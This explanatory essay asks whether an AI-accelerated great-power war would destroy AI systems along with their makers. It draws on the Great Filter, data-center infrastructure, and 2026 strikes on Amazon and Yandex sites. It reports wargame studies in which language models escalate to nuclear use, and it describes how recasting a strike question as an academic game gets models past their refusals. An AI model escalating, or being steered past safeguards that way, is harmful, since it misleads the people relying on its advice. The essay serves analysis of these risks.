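# Would a great-power war sped up by AI destroy the AI systems along with their makers?

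## What does the question ask, and why does it arise?

A war between great powers could end a civilization and the artificial intelligence (AI) it had built. In this scenario, states build AI into their weapons, early-warning systems and war planning. In a crisis, events move faster than leaders can follow, and a large war breaks out that nobody fully chose. The war wrecks the power grids, data centers and chip factories that the AI needs, so the AI stops working too. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, has roughly this in mind when warning that such a war could bring "the demise of both artificial and biological technical civilisations".

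Much of the question is about physical facts, such as how far a blast reaches, how long the diesel lasts, and how soon a chip fails. But the debate about it comes largely from astronomy.

### The empty sky

The Fermi paradox is that nobody sees any sign of other civilizations, although the universe seems to offer many places for them. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Hanson (1998) explained why this should be surprising. Life on Earth has moved into every niche it could reach, and it takes only a few members of a species to try a new one, even if all the others would rather stay where they are. Within a million years, a short time on the scale of the galaxy, some descendants of a species like humanity should reach the stars. Astronomers would notice if, for example, they turned a star's asteroids into solar collectors, because this would change the star's spectrum and brightness. But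 astronomers can explain what they see with physical processes that don't involve life.

The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever step or steps keep nearly all matter and life from becoming a civilization that spreads through space. He lists nine steps toward such a civilization, starting with a suitable star system and the first reproducing molecule and ending with an explosion of colonies. Humanity is at the eighth. If the hard step lies in the past (the origin of complex cells, say), humans are a rare fluke and may have a decent future. If it lies between the eighth step and the ninth, something nearly always kills or stalls civilizations at about humanity's present stage, and it has not happened to humans yet.

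In *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) report that some critics see no paradox because the search has barely begun, and reply that even a short search would have revealed an explosion of colonies by now. That reply seems right for expansion on the scale Hanson describes, but much weaker for a few quiet probes.

Nuclear war is an old candidate for a filter that lies ahead. Hanson allows it, provided that the war comes before the civilization has spread across its solar system, since bombs on one planet leave colonies elsewhere intact. AI looks like another candidate, but it faces the visibility objection, which is that AI that destroys its makers cannot explain the empty sky, because the AI itself would survive, spread and be seen. Even if civilizations regularly built superintelligent AIs that killed them, the AIs would remain, with their own uses for matter and energy,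 and the argument about expansion does not require the colonists to be biological. Hanson made the point in a parenthesis: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Lewis (2015) expanded that remark into an essay, *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*.

Lewis also draws the stronger conclusion that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should expect hostile AI to be what destroys civilizations, because otherwise space would contain many hostile AIs. Miller, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, also treats these two risks as anti-correlated and uses Bayesian models, which track how evidence should shift belief, to work out the implications for humanity's prospects.

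Readers of the essay's forum version, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, offered several replies to its argument. One proposed that an AI might expand at so close to the speed of light that a young civilization would have at most a few hundred years to see it coming. Another suggested that an AI might not seek resources beyond its home system. Both replies keep the AI alive and then make an assumption about its speed or its goals. A joint loss needs no such assumption, because if the war that kills the makers also deprives the AI of chips and power, no AI remains to spread.

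This explanation works only if the war comes before a civilization has autonomous industry. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that once a civilization has both AI and autonomous industry, it is hard to explain why it would send out no probes at all, not even quiet ones. A war after that point would have to destroy factories that no longer needed their makers.

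Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, describes how humanity and its machines could both be lost without a war. In this scenario, birth rates fall until the population dies out, and the machines, being only tools, "will cease operating once humanity is extinct". Dougan attributes this to the machines' lack of consciousness, which seems mistaken, because a machine with power and spare parts would keep running and one without them would stop, whether or not it was conscious.

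### What an AI system consists of

When people say "the model", they usually mean a file. It holds the weights, a very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and anyone with access can copy the file as often as they like. The file does nothing until processors run it. For each word of output, they have to read weights from fast memory and do arithmetic on them. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so operators split them across several chips joined by very fast network links.

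*What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the standard unit as an NVIDIA rack a little over two meters tall with 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). The rack uses more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes and about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center uses. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and fans cannot remove it fast enough. Coolant therefore runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and cooling equipment outside the building releases it into the air. Electricity comes from the grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, with diesel generators as backup. The plans for one of Anthropic's sites include 238 of them. A data center can shut down with every chip intact because a pump, a transformer or a gas pipeline has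 failed.

The equipment depends on technicians who replace dead parts, utility crews, fuel suppliers, and the companies that make the chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it prints the finest circuits with machines it buys from a single Dutch firm, ASML.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest site as of November, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis follows at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. At 100 kilowatts a rack, Abilene's 824 megawatts would power roughly eight thousand racks. These figures cover only the computing equipment. For operators like Amazon, Epoch AI adds about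 a fifth by default for cooling and other overhead at peak, which would take New Carlisle past 1,200 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates the figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

These sizes will soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028.

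Epoch AI's database covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts with overhead, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. On average, the sites use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. The United States has the most large sites, including 14 in Texas. Large sites are hard to hide because their rows of cooling equipment are visible from orbit.

An attacker could destroy every site in the database and still miss thousands of machines that could run a frontier model. In September, when the database held 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing. Running one copy of a model takes very little of the total. The giant campuses exist to train new models and to serve enormous numbers of users at once, but a terabyte of weights fits in the memory of a handful of the 72 GPUs in a single rack.

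### What counts as survival

Saying that "the AI survived" a war could mean three different things, which people often confuse. The AI system might be *running on*, meaning that it still computes on the equipment it already has, perhaps in a data center with its own gas supply. It might have only *stored survival*, meaning that its weights are on a drive in a vault with no equipment to run them. Or it might manage *expansion*, meaning that it adds chips, power and machines faster than it loses them.

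The visibility objection has force only if the surviving AI expands. An AI that runs for ten years while its chips fail leaves the sky as empty as one that goes dark in the first hour. So the claim of a joint loss can hold even if many machines are still running a week after the war. It can also hold if any number of drives survive in vaults, as long as nobody ever has a working computer to read them.

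Destroying the makers can also mean two things. A war could destroy a civilization's industry and leave hundreds of millions of people alive, or it could kill everyone, which is much harder. Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008), on an article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses the fall of Rome as its example. The Goths took the city in 410 and hastened the empire's decline, but Europe gradually rebuilt itself into the Renaissance. A collapse like that is a delay of about a thousand years, which is very little for a civilization that might last millions. The collapse that Hanson counts as a possible filter is much more severe and leaves nothing behind that could start over.

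The claim has a weak reading, in which the AI systems stop when the society that ran them falls apart, and a strong reading, in which neither the society nor its AI ever comes back. Explaining the Fermi paradox requires the strong reading, because survivors who rebuilt their industry over a few centuries could train new AI, or load the old weights if the drives had lasted.

### Three grades of war

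Great-power wars vary too much to treat as one thing. Such a war can shut down half the world's chip production and kill relatively few people, or it can burn several hundred cities in an afternoon.

In a *long conventional war*, the powers fight for years with missiles, drones, sabotage and cyberattacks, but no nuclear weapon goes off. Data centers, substations and chip plants become targets, or a blockade cuts off their supplies. Most people survive, and much of the world stays out of the war.

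A *limited nuclear exchange* involves between one and a few hundred warheads. Planners aim most of them at the enemy's forces, which strategists call counterforce targeting. One or two might explode high above the atmosphere, where the blast wouldn't reach anyone on the ground but would send an electromagnetic pulse across a region. Industry outside the target areas survives, though possibly without electricity.

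A *full exchange on cities and industry* involves thousands of warheads and adds countervalue targeting, which means strikes on the enemy's cities and economy. It destroys power plants and ports and kills the people who know how to run them. Smoke from the fires might also cool the climate and ruin harvests in countries that were never bombed, which is the main way such a war could affect the whole world.

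The boundaries between these grades of war are rough, and a conventional war between nuclear powers can escalate through all of them in days. Still, the claim may well be false for one grade and true for another.

### What would have to be true

The strong reading of the claim requires several conditions all to hold, which is less likely than it may seem. If five independent conditions each had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about 33 percent. The conditions here are not independent, because a war large enough to ruin industry everywhere also makes recovery less likely, but each one can still fail separately.

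1. AI helps to bring on a great-power war, or makes a war that was coming anyway faster and larger.
2. The war comes before any AI is self-sufficient, meaning that it and its machines could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely with every human dead, and before people or machines have settled beyond Earth.
3. The war destroys the data centers, or cuts off their power, fuel and parts, in neutral countries as well as in the ones that fight.
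4. Any AI systems that run on wear out before they can replace their own chips and power equipment, so that none of them reaches expansion.
5. Nobody revives the stored weights or builds new AI later, either because no one is left or because the survivors never regain the industry for it.

This sequence can explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations only if it also plays out on nearly every world that builds AI.

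## How could AI bring on or speed up a war between great powers?

The nuclear powers have avoided all-out war with each other since 1945, largely because an attacker could expect to lose its own cities in return. Strategists call the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack *second-strike capability*. It keeps the peace as long as leaders trust their weapons to survive, have time to check whether an attack is real, and see nothing worth the risk of attacking first. AI could weaken any of these conditions.

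Even if humans control every missile, AI could bring on or speed up a war by shaping what those humans see and which options reach them. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

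### Less time to decide

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting the think tank held in February 2026 for more than 60 people who work on nuclear weapons, AI and national security. One panelist argued that delay can be useful in a nuclear crisis, because talking to the other side through diplomats and other human channels slows everyone down and encourages restraint. AI that speeds up the rest of the process could remove those pauses.

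Armed forces have strong reasons to want speed, though. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 holds that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. The strategy is referring to the speed of adopting AI, not of fighting, but commanders adopt these tools partly to act sooner than an enemy can. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told senators that China values AI for targeting and for working out an adversary's intentions (The Washington Times, 2026).

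Speed makes a crisis harder to stop, especially if each side fears that the other will decide first. The reason to go to war still has to come from something else.

### Finding hidden weapons

A second strike depends on weapons that the enemy can't find, mainly missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers how advanced AI might expose both, including by creating a "transparent ocean" where submarines could no longer hide. A state that could locate and destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons might think it could attack safely. The rival would then be under pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. A government that wrongly believes its submarines are visible has the same reason to fire early.

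Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that AI could easily disarm a major power. They discuss AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligent systems would find nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. But a missile submarine is small, the ocean is vast, and physics limits how much useful engine noise gets through churning seawater. The weapons aren't on a network that an attacker could hack, although the systems that carry launch orders might be more vulnerable. The United States also divides its arsenal among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so an attacker would have to defeat all three at about the same time.

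The countermeasures may be more dangerous than the threat. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone cancels it at regular intervals. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimetr. Once activated, it would enable a launch without further decision by the leadership if certain conditions held. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, the nuclear strategist Austin Long explains that Soviet leaders lacked both a clear line of succession and trust between civilians and the military. Long thinks a ruler who refuses to name a successor might be tempted by an AI that imitates the ruler's judgment.

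### False alarms

A government that relies on automatic retaliation, or on launching before enemy missiles land, needs an accurate warning system. Some participants in the February meeting worried that using AI to combine data from many sensors could make an error more likely. Long considers the added risk modest. American early warning systems already process infrared and radar data in a highly automated way, and AI could improve them by comparing a suspected attack with earlier missile launches and with intelligence about the enemy's readiness.

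Long is right to make the comparison with the existing system, but it is hard to test. There have been many missile tests but no nuclear attack on a nuclear power, so nobody can measure how well a system would recognize a real one. Participants also described current models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others.

Long is more cautious about AI that gives advice. American presidents already have the Black Book, a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions. Putting the same pages on a tablet would change little. Long sees more risk in software that guesses what a president wants to know, and still more in software that recommends a course of action, because so little is known about how human judgment interacts with advanced AI.

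### Frontier models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how AI models behave when they make the decisions themselves. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

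On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Payne also gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of going one to three steps further than the model intended, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was a mistake.

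At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). In the remaining game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Models threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent of games. They reached full-scale nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to that level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

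GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them, but the result suggests that a model that looks restrained in one test may not be in another.

The 95 percent figure is weak evidence of how often governments would use nuclear weapons. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that the scenarios are deliberately artificial. The side that escalated further on a turn also gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Players trying to win therefore had a direct reason to escalate, and they had no populations to lose.

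Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different method. They gave eight models written scenarios and a fixed list of responses, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Both studies tested GPT-5.2.

Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring and the way a crisis builds from turn to turn.

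The benchmark's consistency finding may be more useful to a government than either rate. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent), though the countries' real doctrines may explain some of that difference.

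The framing and language of a prompt can change how models respond to questions about nuclear strikes. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching one, but that all nine would consider it as a move in an academic game. In that game, only one side had nuclear weapons, and firing them won. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in the study recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

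These experiments show that a model won't reliably advise caution when the people using it aren't cautious themselves. They can't establish how a president would treat its advice, or whether advisers would notice that a second run gave a different answer.

### Could AI advice make war less likely?

Leo Keay makes the case for such advice in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for RUSI, a British defense think tank. Keay thinks Payne's games offer limited insight into real escalation, and tried a method closer to staff work. Keay supplied a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. Keay ran the process hundreds of times on scenarios that included a war over Taiwan in 2030.

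In these runs, a side tended to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the regional war, well before its own state was in danger. The strikes were usually limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay argues that leaders get into trouble when they are too confident in a simple picture of how a war will unfold, and that AI could show them many more of the ways it might go.

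This seems most convincing for peacetime planning, when a staff has months to question the results. A president with only minutes to decide can't study hundreds of possible wars. AI could help in a crisis in more modest ways, such as rerouting messages after an attack has damaged communications. Long also suggests that AI-assisted targeting may prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

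Participants in the February meeting reached no overall conclusion on whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely. They thought the answer depended on what AI was used for and what humans still controlled. The Federation's policy options include keeping launch authority away from AI, avoiding designs that automatically shorten deliberation, and testing human operators together with the software. It also wants a new review before any tool built for maintenance or logistics is used in decision-making.

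### Attacking before a rival gets ahead

AI could also give states something new to fight about. Many governments and companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, to change the balance of power. A government that expects a rival to gain an overwhelming advantage may start a preventive war because it would rather fight now than submit later.

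Experts disagree about how strong the temptation would be. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that would shape it and rate the danger much lower than Hendrycks and colleagues do. Much depends on what leaders believe. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking a huge risk over a danger they can't see clearly.

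Attacking a rival to stop it from building AGI is already a subject of public debate. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for a Washington think tank, examines how AGI could affect the rivalry between the United States and China. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, the report recommends that Washington rehearse how and when it might intervene to stop China from reaching AGI first. Stokes has discussed options ranging from diplomacy to bombing the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, and he accepts that bombing them could lead to full-scale war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called it reckless to attack a nuclear power because its data centers *might* be used for AGI.

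Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, replied that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war. He proposed retaliating against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the United States. Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government, and at the time the two countries were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety. Still, the exchange shows how a strike meant to stop one project could quickly lead to a wider conflict.

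### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start covertly, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers as a last resort. If every state expects this, none has much reason to race.

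AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that states would make such threats. No government could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence only peacefully, since the same system might let the rival defeat that government's nuclear deterrent.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in an important way, because it requires a state to act on its judgment of a rival's research before that research succeeds. A nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack, which is hard to miss. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal assumes. A state could miss the signs of progress, which would make its threat useless, or see signs that aren't there and start a war by mistake.

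In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney begin their case against MAIM with its comparison to nuclear deterrence. They also question whether one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Defenders of MAIM answer that AI research could become fully autonomous, with AI systems improving their successors, and that this is the most likely way for a small lead to become dominance. That would make a strike more urgent, but it would also leave less time to detect the need for one.

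*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better defenses could make MAIM dangerously unstable. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the milder steps that were supposed to come before a missile attack would no longer work, and MAIM would rest on the threat of missile attack alone.

Other proposals are meant to remove the reason to strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, so that a rival would gain little by attacking. This strategy conflicts with MAIM, which can deter only as long as the data centers remain vulnerable.

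### AI infrastructure as a target

In a war over territory, an attacker would have to divide its missiles among data centers, airfields, ports and power stations. In a war over AI, data centers would be the reason for the attack and probably among the first targets. Retaliation of the kind Hu proposes would put the attacker's data centers at risk too.

A preventive war would also tend to come early, because its purpose is to strike before the rival's AI becomes decisive. That is probably before any AI can maintain itself without people, so this route to war makes it more likely that AI would still depend on its makers when the fighting began. An AI system that understood this would have its own reasons to avoid such a war.

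But an attacker might be able to stop a rival from training its next model by hitting only a few very large campuses, which would leave existing models running elsewhere. For the AI to be lost along with its makers, the war would have to spread far beyond those campuses. Attacks on data centers have a precedent, since Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

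## What have wartime strikes on data centers shown?

Microsoft found that Russia aimed some of its first cruise missiles of 2022 at Ukrainian government data centers, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), a post by CEOBS, a British group that studies the environmental damage of war. Such attacks became common in 2026. The post cites a conservative estimate of 27 by October 17, and more have followed.

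In the best-documented cases, the attackers used drones that fly into a target and explode. Such drones typically cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while a large AI campus costs billions.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

In March, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Amazon told its customers that the strikes had damaged the facilities and interrupted their power supply, and that water from the fire suppression had caused further damage.

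Iranian drones hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in April, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026).

Amazon divides its cloud business into regions, and each region into several "availability zones", which are clusters of one or more data centers. It keeps the zones apart so that a fire or power failure in one should leave the others running. This works well against accidents. If each of three zones had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, independently of the others, all three would fail in the same month about once in a million months. But an enemy can attack all three on the same night, and then their failures are not independent. On September 15, Amazon said that the damage had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

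The company also said that it could not restore some of the resources and data at these sites. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, reports in its explainer *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* that Amazon permanently lost the customer data in one Emirati zone and in every zone in Bahrain. Six months after the first strikes, Amazon was still trying to recover data from two other Emirati zones.

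Amazon said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying out data they could still reach. Only customers whose sole copy was in the ruined facilities lost data permanently.

### Data centers in Kyiv

Russian forces stepped up their strikes on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications from mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thinks the Kremlin was looking for other ways to win after setbacks on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Russia's Defense Ministry said Russia struck the data centers because they processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian military.

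Russian strikes on September 23 and 24 damaged equipment at several Kyiv internet companies, including CityHost and MiroHost, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026). On September 27, Russia's Defense Ministry said its forces had hit data centers run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar. They used Geran drones, the Russian version of an Iranian design, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that the strikes cut off internet access for about 100,000 households.

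Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two strikes in the same city that had very different results. On September 25, Russian forces damaged a data center that the company Datagroup ran in an office building. Datagroup said that all its services kept running from backup sites. On September 26, Russian forces hit a data center run by another company, Cosmonova, also in an office building. Cosmonova had to shut it down, and several television channels went off the air.

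By October 8, Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies and had struck some of them more than once.

### Yandex

Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, which provides Russians with search, email, taxis, payments and cloud computing. Ukrainian drones struck three of the company's six major data centers in four days.

The first attack, on October 8, started a fire at a data center in the town of Sasovo and shut the facility down completely. The building stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies defense companies, and Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) leaves open whether the plant or the data center was the target. Yandex reported a power outage and moved the work to its other sites. Its system still worked after this attack, but connectivity on its network fell to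 about 70 percent of normal, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026), and the company warned that customers might be unable to create new cloud resources.

On October 9, drones knocked out several modules of a data center in Kaluga. Overnight on October 11, drones halted another data center near Vladimir. Yandex then switched its cloud platform to emergency mode, which the analyst Eldar Murtazin took to mean that it had run out of spare capacity.

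The effects spread well beyond Yandex. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists problems with news sites, the app of a large restaurant chain, an airport's online services and the continuous glucose monitoring that some people with diabetes use. Some users of Yandex's payment service couldn't access their money. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis or food. Yandex's AI voice assistant, Alice, also went down.

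Yandex had prepared for a smaller loss by regularly practicing shutting down one data center and shifting its load to the other five. If all six were the same size, it could pass that test while using up to five-sixths of its total capacity. To keep everything running after losing three, it could never use more than half. Few companies would pay for that much idle equipment. Yandex also changed its user agreement on October 11 to disclaim liability for drone and missile attacks, which suggests that it hadn't allowed for them before.

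The distance between sites did not help much either. Ukrainian drones could reach Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir, even though each is more than 200 kilometers from the other two, far enough that no single fire, flood or local power failure would affect all three.

### What Yandex recovered

Radio Svoboda's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы*, published on October 12, estimated that Yandex's data centers would take months to recover and that replacement equipment would take up to half a year to arrive. But Yandex restored services without waiting for new equipment. Russia's digital ministry helped it find reserve sites, and by October 14 the company had moved its key systems there, according to Черников, in *Минцифры помогло Яндексу найти новые площадки после пожаров в ЦОД*.

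By November 10, Yandex had recovered 97.16 percent of the data customers stored on its cloud platform. The other 2.84 percent is permanently lost. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) attributes the loss to critical equipment damage combined with a lack of backups. Customers who had used the platform's own backup tools lost no data.

Disk, the file storage service for ordinary users, came back more slowly but more completely. On November 19, six weeks after the first strike, users could reach 99.55 percent of its data and all the main functions worked again, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026). By December 2 the figure was 99.99 percent, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

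Damage to three buildings disrupted Yandex for weeks and permanently destroyed a small share of its data. The disruption could be very serious for a diabetic who needed the glucose readings, but the permanent loss matters more to whether an AI system outlasts a war.

### The supercomputers

The data centers that Ukraine hit also held the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI models. Two of them, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were at Sasovo, where the fire broke out, and the third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. They run on A100 processors designed by the American company Nvidia.

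Russia would have had great trouble replacing these chips. Sanctions have cut it off from advanced processors since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and it has no domestic equivalent. Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but later fell below 100th, as sanctions made it difficult for the company to upgrade its equipment. In mid-October, the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set Russian AI back further, since the chips would be hard to replace, but to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia was already so far behind.

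The supercomputers were undamaged, according to ServerNews. Radio Svoboda's *Три суперкомпьютера "Яндекса" перенесены на новые площадки* reports that Yandex had moved all three to new sites by October 26, less than three weeks after the first strike.

An attack can shut down a data center and leave its most valuable contents intact, so a government that bombs a campus to stop a rival's AI project may gain only a few weeks. The largest modern systems would be harder to move, since few empty buildings could supply hundreds of megawatts and the liquid cooling that the newest racks need. But an owner could still salvage the racks and divide them among smaller sites.

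The rescue also depended on people to find new buildings, disconnect the machines, truck them across the country and get them running again. If the strikes had been part of a war that killed the engineers or stopped the trucks, the undamaged chips might have stayed in the unpowered buildings permanently.

### After the Yandex strikes

Attacks continued after the Vladimir strike. Within a week, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. ServerNews reports an attack on a Sberbank site in the city of Balakovo, probably the same one, and says all systems kept working normally. Drones also attacked a data center in the Leningrad region that belongs to VK, a large Russian internet company.

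On October 18, someone tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, a NATO member that is not at war. CEOBS notes claims that Russia commissioned the arson, and thinks the more likely target was equipment for the satellite network Starlink. A few days earlier, the war scholar OBrien (2026) had predicted in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that data centers would become accepted strategic targets and would also be attacked in conflicts short of war.

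The strikes' military value is less clear than the disruption they caused. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the Yandex strikes had reduced the number of Russian bots on social media. Some cybersecurity experts measured a drop of about half, but others soon disputed this.

In the Gulf, the threat of strikes has begun to change where companies build data centers. In September, the United Arab Emirates started revising its plans for AI data centers. Stargate UAE, a campus originally meant to cover ten square miles, is reportedly under review. Iran has threatened it by name. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connecting them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Amazon has promised to replace its damaged equipment, but neither it nor Microsoft, Oracle or Google, which also have data centers in the region, can promise customers that there won't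 be more strikes.

### Protecting the buildings

Data centers are difficult to defend because they are large, stay in one place and depend on several systems that all have to work. They have typically been about 100,000 square feet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and those that train frontier AI can be much larger. The Council contrasts these fixed sites with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October.

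Concrete roofs or underground halls could protect a data center's chips from a small drone. But the transformers, backup generators and much of the cooling equipment usually stand outdoors, and an attacker who hit those could still shut the data center down. The owner would then have to repair the outage, but with the chips and drives intact, would be in a much better position than Amazon in Bahrain.

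Governments have started to consider such measures. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said in September that the military leadership had discussed how to protect data centers, and that officials were working on direct protection and "unconventional solutions". Russia's digital and defense ministries have taken up the issue too. Air defenses may help at a few important sites, but the missiles and guns used there would be unavailable to guard power stations or airfields.

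### Keeping copies elsewhere

Yandex has made more definite changes to its software and to where it puts its machines. It now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines, and it is spreading its cloud computing across a growing number of independent sites in Russia's regions. During the crisis it advised customers to rent backup capacity from three competitors, including VK, which later had a data center attacked as well. Copies protect a service only if they are somewhere the enemy can't or won't strike, so copies with another Russian company offered less protection than copies abroad would have.

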